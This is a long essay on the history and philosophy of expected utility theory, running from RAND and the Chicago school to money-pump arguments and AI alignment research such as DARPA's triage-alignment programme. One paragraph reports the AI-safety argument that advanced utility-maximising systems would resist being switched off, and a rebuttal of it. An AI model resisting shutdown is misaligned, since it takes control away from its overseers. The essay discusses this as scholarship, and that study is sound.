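In about 1952 Merrill Flood, a RAND mathematician, offered a babysitting job to whichever of his three teenage children would do it for the least money. He let them form coalitions to get a better result as a group. After a week they still had no agreement, and the winning bid was 90 cents. Flood calculated the payoffs, judged the bid grossly irrational, and compared his children to nations that stay at war because they can't compromise.

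*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, by Erickson and five co-authors, begins its first chapter with this story. Flood had become sceptical of game theory by then, but Erickson and colleagues point out that neither he nor his fellow analysts ever doubted that rationality was a matter of rules, "the more mechanical the better". They think the Cold War added this assumption. The economist Jacob Marschak, for example, saw that logic and arithmetic don't cover decisions under uncertainty, so he postulated further rules and defined rational behaviour as following them.

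People had used mechanical rules for centuries without thinking them the essence of reason. An 1842 account of Charles Babbage's planned computer separated the "mechanical branch" of mathematics from the work of the intellect. Routine calculation had little prestige because employers gave it to badly paid clerks, and later to machines. Erickson and colleagues therefore ask why American social scientists came to treat such calculation as a model of good judgement. Their answer is the fear of nuclear war, which produced decisions "too consequential to be left to human reason alone". They argue that neither mathematical logic nor the spread of computers is enough to explain the change.

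Their best evidence is that people who disagreed about almost everything else shared the assumption. Simon favoured rules of thumb, while the economists insisted on optimising. Schelling doubted that games in which one side's gain is the other's loss were much use for strategy, and Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. Erickson and colleagues say these people were far from being a unified programme or a school.

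That breadth limits what the thesis can explain about AI. Satisficing follows rules just as expected-utility maximisation does. A faith in rules may explain why both looked like theories of rationality and why programmers found both usable, but it can't explain why AI eventually preferred one of them. The dates also fit the thesis awkwardly. According to Weintraub, the book describes how the debate split into separate academic specialties as Cold War tensions eased and the money ran out. AI researchers took up expected utility in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending.

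Erickson's research on the later history of these theories helps with the second problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where he worked on the subject, he accepted that military funding mattered in the early development of game theory, optimisation and decision theory, but was more interested in how the theories then linked one science to another while narrowing the idea of choice. In 1973, for instance, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals limit their fights. Because animals can inherit strategies, the explanation didn't require them to be rational. Biologists had their own reasons for adopting these theories, and so did the AI researchers who were unhappy with certainty factors.

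### Capitalism and the computer

S. M. Amadae makes a stronger claim about the patrons in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018), writing that military security concerns "drove the development" of game theory, bounded rationality, operations research and systems analysis. Her earlier book, *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), concentrates on rational choice theory, the use of such models throughout the social sciences. According to Foka-Kavalieraki's summary in *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (2025), Amadae argues in the book that the theory grew out of RAND and served to give military leaders a science of strategy, the government a technique for making decisions about society, and the free world a philosophical defence against collectivist and authoritarian ideas.

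The institutional evidence for this is good. Arrow wrote his theorem for RAND, and Hitch took RAND's methods to the Pentagon. The theorem also suits the philosophical purpose of defending democracy. Anyone who claims to know the will of the people has to say what procedure revealed it, and Arrow found a fault in every procedure that uses only people's rankings. But he found the same fault in elections, which makes the theorem an awkward defence of democracy.

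The politics of the people involved are another difficulty. The Cowles Commission did as much as anyone to develop this style of economics. Foka-Kavalieraki quotes a biographer of Milton Friedman who placed its members between John Maynard Keynes and the socialist Oskar Lange, with several closer to Lange. They saw optimisation as a way to manage an economy, and Kantorovich had proposed linear programming in the Soviet Union for much the same reason. Amadae's evidence is therefore stronger on how people used the theory than on why they invented it.

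Philip Mirowski instead puts the computer at the centre. In *Machine Dreams* (2001) he calls the new theorists "cyborgs", because they blended people and machines in their models, and he treats von Neumann as the main figure. Von Neumann certainly connects the utility theorem, the computer and RAND, but that does not necessarily mean he joined the theorem to the computer in AI. AI adopted the theorem about thirty years after the computer. The Logic Theorist ran on a machine named after von Neumann and used neither probabilities nor utilities.

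*Inventing Intelligence* (Penn, 2020), a doctoral thesis, relates the early work of four founders of AI to the priorities of the American military and industry between about 1952 and 1961. Jonnie Penn rejects the story that AI began as a sudden break with the past. He traces Herbert Simon's ideas to management science and operations research, Frank Rosenblatt's to the economics of Friedrich Hayek and a practical school of statistics, John McCarthy's to automatic programming and teaching, and Marvin Minsky's to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In his view, their research helped make it seem normal to organise social behaviour by mathematics.

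Penn's list makes it hard to explain expected utility by military priorities. Only Simon's sources were close to decision theory, and Simon used them to argue against maximising. The four men developed different theories in the same Cold War setting, much as ARPA later supported symbolic AI without requiring a particular account of rationality. The setting may explain why all four wanted to formalise thought, and Penn's argument is about that shared aim.

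In *The Irrational Decision*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) describes how mathematicians of the 1940s set out to design computers that would be ideal rational agents, and settled on a definition of rationality in which every decision is a statistical question of risk. He traces the methods to wartime research. A sympathetic review, Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, emphasises that this happened gradually, as better algorithms and machines encouraged researchers to take on more kinds of problem and each success encouraged the next attempt. The review compares the result to a hammer that people also use on screws and boards. It also mentions that Minsky once mocked Recht's own machine learning research as a revival of optimisation from the 1930s, which, if he was right, means that some of these methods are older than the war.

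Jeremy Kun largely agrees with Recht that people overextend mathematical rationality, but he thinks Recht blames the wrong thing. Recht's book criticises school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, some cancer screening and the use of behavioural economics to "nudge" the public. Kun objects that computers played at most an incidental part in these policies, and that officials could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. The researchers who hoped computing would bring about a utopia mostly did not make the policies, and Kun found no evidence in the book linking them to the people who did.

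His objection is fair, and historians of AI should also have to show the steps between a wartime origin and a modern result. For expected utility in AI, some of these steps are on record, such as Horvitz's citation of von Neumann and Morgenstern and ARPA's funding of work on influence diagrams. But they came long after the 1940s, when planners mostly optimised without probabilities. The first AI programs mostly relied on search.

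### Analysts who knew their limits

William Thomas objects that many histories of this kind are "morality tales" in which naive experts put too much faith in science, cause a disaster and leave the historian to diagnose the error. His *Rational Action* (2015) covers operations research, systems analysis and related subjects in Britain and America between 1940 and 1960, according to Tom Kelsey's review in Reviews in History. In his reply to the review, Thomas adds that historians may have an unconscious stake in these tales, because such stories make historians look like the only people who understand science.

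The experts he studied were often modest. In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett, who advised the British Admiralty, insisted that military officers, not scientists, ultimately defined what made a decision more rational. Analysts in the United States assumed that officers' choices already had some logic, and used mathematics to look for mistakes in it. They also disagreed about how widely they could apply their methods. In 1957 Russell Ackoff, president of the American operations research society, urged its members to take on national planning. Hitch answered that they were better suited to "lower-level problems".

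Thomas's claim that systems analysts never meant to replace officers' judgement fits the analysts of 1957 better than those of 1947. RAND's early ambitions make it hard to accept for the late 1940s. Hounshell quotes a 1947 memorandum in which John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, argued that wartime successes with small parts of warfare suggested treating "the entire subject" the same way. Paxson's bombing study followed, and Hitch's caution came after RAND had seen what happened to that study.

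Blackett's principle also gives a reason not to play down the patrons' influence. If officers decide what counts as a better decision, the patron supplies the objective even when the analyst is humble and independent.

However, the Air Force didn't always control RAND. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein in RAND. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down. The Air Force gave way, and Zuckert's deputy reported in 1962 that he had agreed to the old terms "with a gun at our head". Historians who explain RAND's ideas by the Air Force's wishes have to account for RAND's ability to resist them.

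### Machines with prejudices

Some early researchers had a different idea of what a machine should learn to do. Mendon-Plasek's *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* studies work on learning programs between 1950 and 1953. One of its subjects is Donald MacKay, a British physicist who had worked on radar for the Admiralty. MacKay wanted a machine to show originality, independent opinions and even prejudices.

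MacKay's example was recognising a triangle. A machine could compare each shape with a stored template, but it might fail on shapes its designer hadn't foreseen. He suggested that it should instead learn the movements needed to trace the outline, as a blindfolded person would with a finger. It could then combine these movements into new ones and try them out. Two machines with different histories would form different concepts, and both might be right. MacKay accepted that such a machine could not be objective.

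Anthony Oettinger, a young American at Cambridge, wrote a program in 1952 that answered one number with another and changed its responses according to whether a person approved. He added random variation so that it could make mistakes, because a program that never tries anything new can't learn a new response. He also made it slowly forget. Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers in London, wrote in their 1953 textbook that a genius who was told that the moon is made of green cheese might not just accept or reject the claim, but consider it in detail and perhaps discover a law of nature.

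Mendon-Plasek contrasts these researchers with Simon, who assumed there is one rational course of action for anyone with all the relevant information, and chose problems he could state without ambiguity, such as chess. MacKay and the others started from ambiguous problems that might have several correct answers, such as how to read a mark that can be the letter O in one place and a zero in another.

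Funding alone does not explain the contrast, because neither military money nor maximising ruled out an interest in context. Little of this work relied on the American military. Oettinger had a fellowship, industry paid for several of the Booths' computers, and MacKay toured American laboratories on a Rockefeller scholarship, which Warren Weaver arranged. But Oliver Selfridge, the American who did most to popularise similar ideas, worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the armed forces funded. Selfridge cared about context as much as MacKay did, and he also wanted his programs to choose new patterns using a maximisation principle he called "hedony". Oettinger's method, learning from approval, is also close to what later researchers described as maximising reward.

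### Insurance and lottery tickets in Chicago

Foka-Kavalieraki comes closest to a controlled comparison by contrasting two schools of rational choice. She describes one, based at Princeton, RAND and similar places, as mathematical, well funded by the military and aimed at control. The other grew up in the economics department of the University of Chicago around Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Allen Wallis, and later Gary Becker. It relied on small grants, some of them from free-market foundations, and tested theories by their predictions. If expected utility depended on military patrons, we would expect the Chicago economists to have made little use of it.

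In fact they were among the first to use it. In 1948 Friedman and Leonard Savage, both then at Chicago, published "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk", which tried to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that each extra dollar can be worth less than the last over one range of wealth and more than the last over another.

Suppose a man has $20,000. To him, each $1,000 is worth 3 units of utility below $15,000, 1 unit between $15,000 and $30,000, and 2 units above $30,000, where the money would lift him into a different social class. He faces two decisions:

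| | Insurance | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 | $10 |
| What it covers or offers | 1% chance of losing $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 chance of $80,000 |
| Average value in money | $100 | $8 |
| Utility of the price | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| Average value in utility | 0.01 × (5 × 1 + 5 × 3) = 0.20 | 0.0001 × (10 × 1 + 70 × 2) = 0.015 |

Both purchases lose money on average but raise his expected utility, so he makes them. Friedman and Savage didn't suppose that anyone does these sums. They compared the buyer to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls.

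The paper isn't strong evidence that the theory didn't need military patrons, because its authors had ties to them. Friedman, Savage, Stigler and Wallis had all worked in the wartime Statistical Research Group, and the paper draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern's new treatment of utility. Foka-Kavalieraki plays down the wartime connection because Friedman and Stigler were junior members. But Wallis, whom she counts among the founders of the Chicago school, was the group's director of research. Mirowski goes to the other extreme and says the Chicago school consolidated through the group. If he is right, military research lies behind both schools and can't explain the difference between them.

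The two schools also mixed after the war. The Cowles Commission, which had a RAND contract, was at the University of Chicago until 1955, and Friedman often went to its seminars even though he disliked its approach. James Buchanan, one of the three leading figures in Amadae's history of rational choice, took his doctorate at Chicago, and Foka-Kavalieraki places him in the Chicago tradition. Her statement that the traditions are unconnected is too strong. The comparison shows that economists could keep using the theory without a military patron once they had it, but it can't show what they would have done if the military had never funded any of this work.

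Her claims about the funding are also hard to reconcile. She argues that money shaped the agenda of both schools, but also that Chicago received too little to shape one. Her best evidence of a funded institution protecting its interests is RAND's suppression of a report that the economist Ronald Coase prepared for it in 1963. The report recommended auctioning radio frequencies instead of letting officials assign them, and it stayed unpublished for about thirty years. The episode shows that RAND could suppress an unwelcome conclusion about policy, but it has no bearing on the axioms of choice.

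The Chicago and RAND schools used the theory for different purposes. Both had a person maximising a utility function, but economists in Chicago used the function to predict what people would do, while analysts at RAND used it, or something like it, to work out what a commander should do. Friedman complained that his more mathematical colleagues offered "formal models of imaginary worlds", and he wanted predictions that the facts could refute. Becker allowed people to be selfish, altruistic, loyal or spiteful, as long as they chose what they preferred from the options they had. Foka-Kavalieraki presents that flexibility as a Chicago achievement, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms didn't require selfishness either.

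AI adopted the second use. Someone who writes down an objective and builds a machine to maximise it is in Dantzig's position, not Friedman's. Foka-Kavalieraki's distinction between a science of control and a science of choice is therefore more useful for understanding AI than her explanation based on funding, because companies with no military contract design their machines the same way.

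## What expected utility leaves out of human reasoning and values

The axioms of expected utility theory could be right even if the Air Force had commissioned all of them. A theory's origin may explain why people believe it, but doesn't settle whether they should. Critics need objections that would hold regardless of who funded the theory, and defenders need an argument that doesn't rely on its success.

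The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out the best such argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He imagines a job candidate in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract again, is $60 poorer, and would make the same swaps again.

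A candidate who knows which offers are coming can protect herself by paying for the first swap, becoming an assistant professor, and refusing the second. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now tells her that she can pay $20 to end the conversation and keep the full professorship. If she declines, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if she declines that too, for the assistant post.

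She reasons backwards from the last offer, as Bellman would have done. She would accept that offer, because she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and she would choose associate. So at the start she is choosing between being an associate professor and being a full professor with $20 less. She prefers the full professorship even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept the same contract for free by declining all three offers.

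Similar reasoning applies to independence. The planner described earlier may lose no more than one lorry per trip on average. She prefers plan A to plan B, but if a coin toss may send her to plan C instead, she prefers B to A. If her orders are to use B on heads and C on tails, she knows that after heads she will be free to switch to A and will want to, because B will then exceed her limit. Switching would cut her average delivery from 50 tons to 35. She would therefore give up a ton of cargo to have the switch forbidden, though she could keep that ton by not switching.

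Gustafsson rejects her obvious defence, which is to make a plan and stick to it, because he holds that a choice should depend only on the possibilities that remain. He concludes that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence, but that the argument for continuity does not quite succeed. He adds that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dean, since he is asking what rationality requires and not what is useful, though an engineer has more reason to care how often a machine will meet one.

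### A Fabergé egg and a wedding album

Completeness is the most disputed of the axioms. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962) that it was perhaps the most questionable of them, and that he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. He showed that without it, a theorist can still assign expected utilities so that preferred lotteries get higher numbers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

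Anyone who denies completeness has to distinguish being unable to rank two options from being indifferent between them. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it, just as she would prefer a pot of $11 to a pot of $10. If she still has no preference, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap rather than indifference.

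A sceptic can answer that she has a preference but doesn't know what it is. That may be true of the egg, but it is less convincing for one of the Air Force generals whom RAND's economists wanted to question. He might be sure that saving one of his men is worth more than $2 million and less than $6 million, and have no settled figure in between. He would spend $200 million to save 200 men. He would have no preference between spending $400 million to save 100 men and not spending it, and cutting the cost to $390 million would not give him one. A theorist can represent him by a set of utility functions, one for each figure in his range, and say that he prefers one plan to another only if every function ranks it higher.

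Ruth Chang, who did much to develop the small-improvement argument, thinks such options may still be comparable. She holds that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, so completeness would still fail.

Thornley credits Chang with a money pump against such preferences. The owner of the egg and a dollar swaps them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't consider worse than the album. She has lost a dollar, but nothing forced her to make both swaps. Gustafsson answers that if a series of choices is irrational, some part of it must be irrational. Since neither swap goes against her preferences, he would conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational.

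Thornley replies that she can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. The policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy would make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B, as worse than A, and she liked C even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Knowing that both later options were worse, she would not have turned down A.

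The policy's drawback is that it makes her choices depend on the past. Two people with the same tastes may face the same choice between the album and the egg, and only the one who has given up a dollar has to keep the album. That breaks Gustafsson's rule about the possibilities that remain, but the drawback seems minor. People regularly take account of what they have already given up, and a machine can keep a record of it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when small changes of this kind reveal incomplete preferences, and find that such cases need not threaten rational choice.

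Some writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently advanced system will avoid strategies that are certain to leave it worse off, and will therefore maximise expected utility. They conclude that such a system is likely to resist being switched off. Thornley points out that no theorem shows that avoiding these strategies requires maximising expected utility. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, but it starts from a loss function, which already ranks every result. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to someone who rejects it. Advanced systems may still have complete preferences if developers train them on a single score.

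### Apples and promises

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists had left no room for acting on principle. He tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

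If the first boy had wanted the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it because he thought it was right, even though it went against his own interest. Sen called the first motive sympathy and the second commitment. He thought a single ranking could not describe a person's interests, welfare and actual choices together, and suggested that people also rank the rankings they might have.

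The best reply is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns what people prefer, not why. If a boy reliably takes the small apple, his utility function gives it a higher number, whether he acts from kindness, duty or concern for his teeth. This is correct, but principles can also make choices depend on what else is on offer. In a later example of Sen's, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds two but would leave the last one. Her preference between an apple and nothing reverses when only one apple is left. A utility function can represent both choices only if the theorist treats "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes.

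Elizabeth Anderson raised a broader objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people value things in different ways, such as using, loving, admiring or respecting them, and that these are not different amounts of a single kind of value. Respecting a person largely means refusing to treat them in certain ways. On similar grounds, she criticised inferring the value of a life from wages for dangerous work. A miner who takes a risky job to feed his children may be meeting an obligation to them, and his wage doesn't show what he thinks his life is worth.

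Someone who respects promises will not usually break one so that two strangers keep theirs. Defenders of expected utility can represent this by assigning a penalty only to promises she breaks herself. If the penalty is 10 units of utility, she will not break a promise just to make strangers keep theirs, however many strangers there are. But she would still break it for a gain of 11 units, and a person may think that some promises should not be broken for any gain.

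Making the penalty for breaking a promise infinite doesn't help. Any chance of breaking one, even one in a billion, would then outweigh everything else, so a person could never safely make a promise. An infinite penalty also violates continuity, which requires that some probability of disaster be small enough to accept for a definite gain. Gustafsson found no complete money-pump argument for continuity, so people who give a duty absolute priority are breaking the axiom with the weakest defence. On Anderson's view, a person who will not trade a duty for a benefit must still decide how much risk of breaking it to accept, and respect alone doesn't give her a method for deciding, as expected utility does.

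### Choosing whom to become

Expected utility theory starts from a person's preferences and identifies the action that best satisfies them, but people sometimes deliberate about what to want. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where her main example is whether to have a child.

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to a childless life and 6 to life as a parent. She expects that having a child would change these utilities to 4 and 10. She should remain childless according to her present utilities, but have a child according to those she would have as a parent. Whichever she chose, she would later think she had chosen correctly.

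A defender of expected utility can treat a person as uncertain about her own utility function, as Russell's robot is about its owner's. She should then find out more and average over the possible utility functions. This works well when there is a fact to discover, such as whether she likes oysters, but less well when the choice itself would create the preference. If she aims only for as much satisfaction as possible, she has a reason to become someone who is easily pleased.

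### The sixth egg

Savage knew that his theory could not be applied to everything at once. One of his illustrations in *The Foundations of Statistics* is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
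| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The table leaves out almost everything, including whether the guests can eat eggs. Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap", which his theory follows, with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the theory would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, allowing for every possible state of the world. Savage called this ridiculous and thought that people could not even plan a picnic that way. He thought they had to isolate a small problem, which he called a small world, and apply the theory within it. He admitted that he had no practical way to test whether a small world was a safe simplification of the larger one.

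The natural repair is to add a state called "something I haven't thought of". This allows a useful calculation, but the cook can hardly say how a saucer will perform in circumstances he can't describe. Suppose the bowl is better than the saucer by 2 units on average in the cases he has listed, and he gives a 10% chance to everything else. The bowl's advantage is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units, so the saucer is the better choice if it does more than 18 units better on average in the unlisted cases, since 0.1 × 18 = 1.8.

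A decision-maker may do better to keep their options open, or to look for an option that isn't listed, as Simon's students did when they refused to choose between a huge profit and ruin. Expected utility can compare options once they are listed, but it provides no method for finding them. A theory of search, such as Simon's, at least addresses that part of the problem.

### Anything can be an outcome

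Most of these replies work by including whatever matters in the description of the outcome, as defenders of the theory also do with Allais's paradox. The dutiful boy, the polite guest and the keeper of promises can all maximise expected utility if the description of an outcome includes how it came about.

But the candidate in the dean's office could use the same device. She could say that being a full professor after refusing an offer is a different outcome from being one before, and her preferences would no longer form a cycle. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

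One of his examples is a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home. The traveller thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were the mountains. Gustafsson allows these preferences because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home, so there is no cycle.

This seems reasonable, but it depends on judging that cowardice is worth caring about and that having refused a dean's offer is not. The axioms don't supply that judgement. They are more a way of keeping track of someone's values, once somebody has decided which distinctions count, than a test of whether those values make sense. Savage's version of the theory also requires preferences between combinations that can't occur, such as taking the last apple from a bowl that still holds another.

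Assigning numerical values to outcomes can be useful, as it was for the doctors who had to state how bad each kind of mistake would be. But anyone who builds a machine to make decisions this way has to anticipate every relevant distinction and find a way to measure it.

### Two games about nuclear war

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that some decisions should not be left to machines even if machines could make them. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It ran on Project MAC's computer, which ARPA paid for. He was alarmed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy.

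In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which takes judgement and depends on having lived a human life. He argued that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom while nobody knows how to make them wise. John McCarthy's review called the book moralistic and incoherent. Human judgement also has a poor record in some areas where people trust it most. For example, a simple program diagnosed abdominal pain more accurately than a group of physicians did. But Weizenbaum was more concerned with questions that, unlike diagnosis, have no right answer.

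In the mid-1950s, RAND unintentionally ran a rough comparison of the two styles, which John Emery describes in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each designed a simulation of world politics, and both groups called theirs the Cold War Game.

The mathematicians' version had fixed rules. Players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could usually see one another's boards. A table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack, which in the standard case destroyed 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. Olaf Helmer, whose question about countries and utility functions had led Arrow to his theorem, helped to design the game. He wanted experts' judgement to go into the rules rather than the play, and compared the human player to "something like an analogue computer".

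The social scientists considered that design ridiculous. In their game, specialists on each region played the roles of governments and could attempt anything the referees found plausible. Moves were secret, but the referees sometimes leaked part of a move or spread false information. A committee playing "Nature" added events such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The social scientists ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and three senior diplomats from the State Department joined the last round.

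The mathematicians used nuclear weapons several times in their game, while the social scientists never did in theirs. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by using hydrogen bombs on each other, after which a third player, representing an invented Middle East, occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war. W. P. Davison, who played in the social scientists' game, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility", and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions.

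Emery argues that realism engaged the second group's emotions, and through them their moral intuitions, although neither group seems to have explicitly discussed the ethics of nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two games had different players as well as different rules, and there were only a few rounds. Emery also acknowledges that the mathematicians may have been testing the limits of a game they didn't take seriously. Later games at MIT partly support him. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games between 1958 and 1972, but they explained their restraint mostly by deterrence, practicality and reputation.

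Someone maximising expected utility could also give those reasons. A player who gave 30% of a population its real weight would have avoided the bomb in either game. On this reading, the mathematicians' players reasoned no worse than the social scientists' players but had less at stake. Emotion helped the social scientists' players see how bad the outcomes were, which the mathematicians' players had not seen from tables of percentages.

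### Standards instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine several of these objections in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, which researchers commonly define as satisfying one person's preferences as far as possible or, when a system serves many people, their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both definitions. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of the values behind them, that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

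One alternative is for each AI system to meet standards that suit its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. A pupil may prefer a tutor who does the homework for her, for example, but a good tutor declines. The tutor can serve many pupils with different aims without first combining them into one ranking.

Negotiating standards avoids some of the trouble with Arrow's theorem, because people who can't agree on a ranking may still agree on a set of minimum rules. But standards conflict, someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and majority votes on rules may cycle, just as they do on weapons. Developers also have to turn the standards into training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is roughly this kind of written standard, but training on rankings based on it would usually reintroduce a score to maximise.

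*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form and change their preferences partly through their dealings with AI, and that these preferences range from passing wishes to long-term commitments. A developer who measures only whether people get what they say they want can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it provides. This is a serious objection to preference satisfaction as a target. It also makes the alternative harder to specify, because teachers and friends change what people want too, often for the better.

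*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* uses decision theory to determine when an imperfectly aligned system is good enough to use. This depends on how far its values differ from the user's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it. For example, a decision might turn out well only if both the facts and the priorities are right. If a person always has her own priorities right but gets the facts right 80% of the time, her chance of a good decision is 0.8. She should delegate to a system that gets the facts right 95% of the time and shares her priorities in 90% of cases, since 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If it shares them in only 80% of cases, the product is 0.76 and she should decide for herself. Delegating every possible problem to a system would require almost perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs. Expected utility is used here to decide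 whether to delegate, but it does not supply the person's values.

### Triage without a right answer

DARPA is funding research on programs that could make difficult decisions without a human supervising each one. Its 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, defined difficult decisions as those where trusted experts often disagree and no right answer exists, so developers can't test a program by comparing its answers with correct ones. The main example was battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

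In the call, DARPA also considered "hard-coded objective functions" unsuitable for military work, because orders and rules of engagement vary from one situation to the next. It accepted that the makers of self-driving cars might reasonably build the value of each risk into the training, since the rules of the road seldom change. DARPA was therefore seeking, for practical reasons, an alternative to the approach that earlier military funders had helped to develop.

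Researchers give a few trusted experts hard cases and use their answers to measure attributes such as their willingness to take risks and whether they satisfice or maximise. The experts don't have to agree. A program then answers similar cases and receives an alignment score, notionally between 0 and 1, for how closely its attributes match those of the group or one person. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

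In one case in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is more badly injured than someone who was hurt trying to stop the theft. A language model without special instructions treats the thief first, but when told to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first.

The software company Kitware, one of DARPA's contractors, uses a method described in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose treating the thief scores 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other person scores 0.9. For a medic whose target is 0.8, the program treats the other person, and for one whose target is 0.3, it treats the thief. Researchers can change the target without retraining anything. This is still optimisation, because the formula minimises a distance, but the target comes from a particular person and can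 change when that person does.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a test of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each answered triage questions and then rated decision-makers whose choices were more or less like their own. They trusted the similar ones more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a program aligned with them or an unaligned one, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. Deciding for themselves wasn't an option, so the figure doesn't show how many would have preferred it.

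Trust also does not guarantee good treatment. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how far a medic favours patients from her own unit. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A program that copied the medic's preference could therefore score highly for alignment and earn her trust while breaking the rules of her profession. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the standards of a role, which deals with this case better than copying the person who fills it.

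The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. DARPA had planned to move on to mass-casualty disasters, but Kitware describes an extension to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system running. The target for how often people should prefer an aligned program to an unaligned one rose from 60% to 85%. DARPA's *In the Moment* presents the programme as continuing, gives no end date, and now describes its subject as the alignment of "super intelligence".

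British military medics tried the method at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. They answered triage questions on a computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that this "medic" was an AI system. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence laboratory, gave no results.
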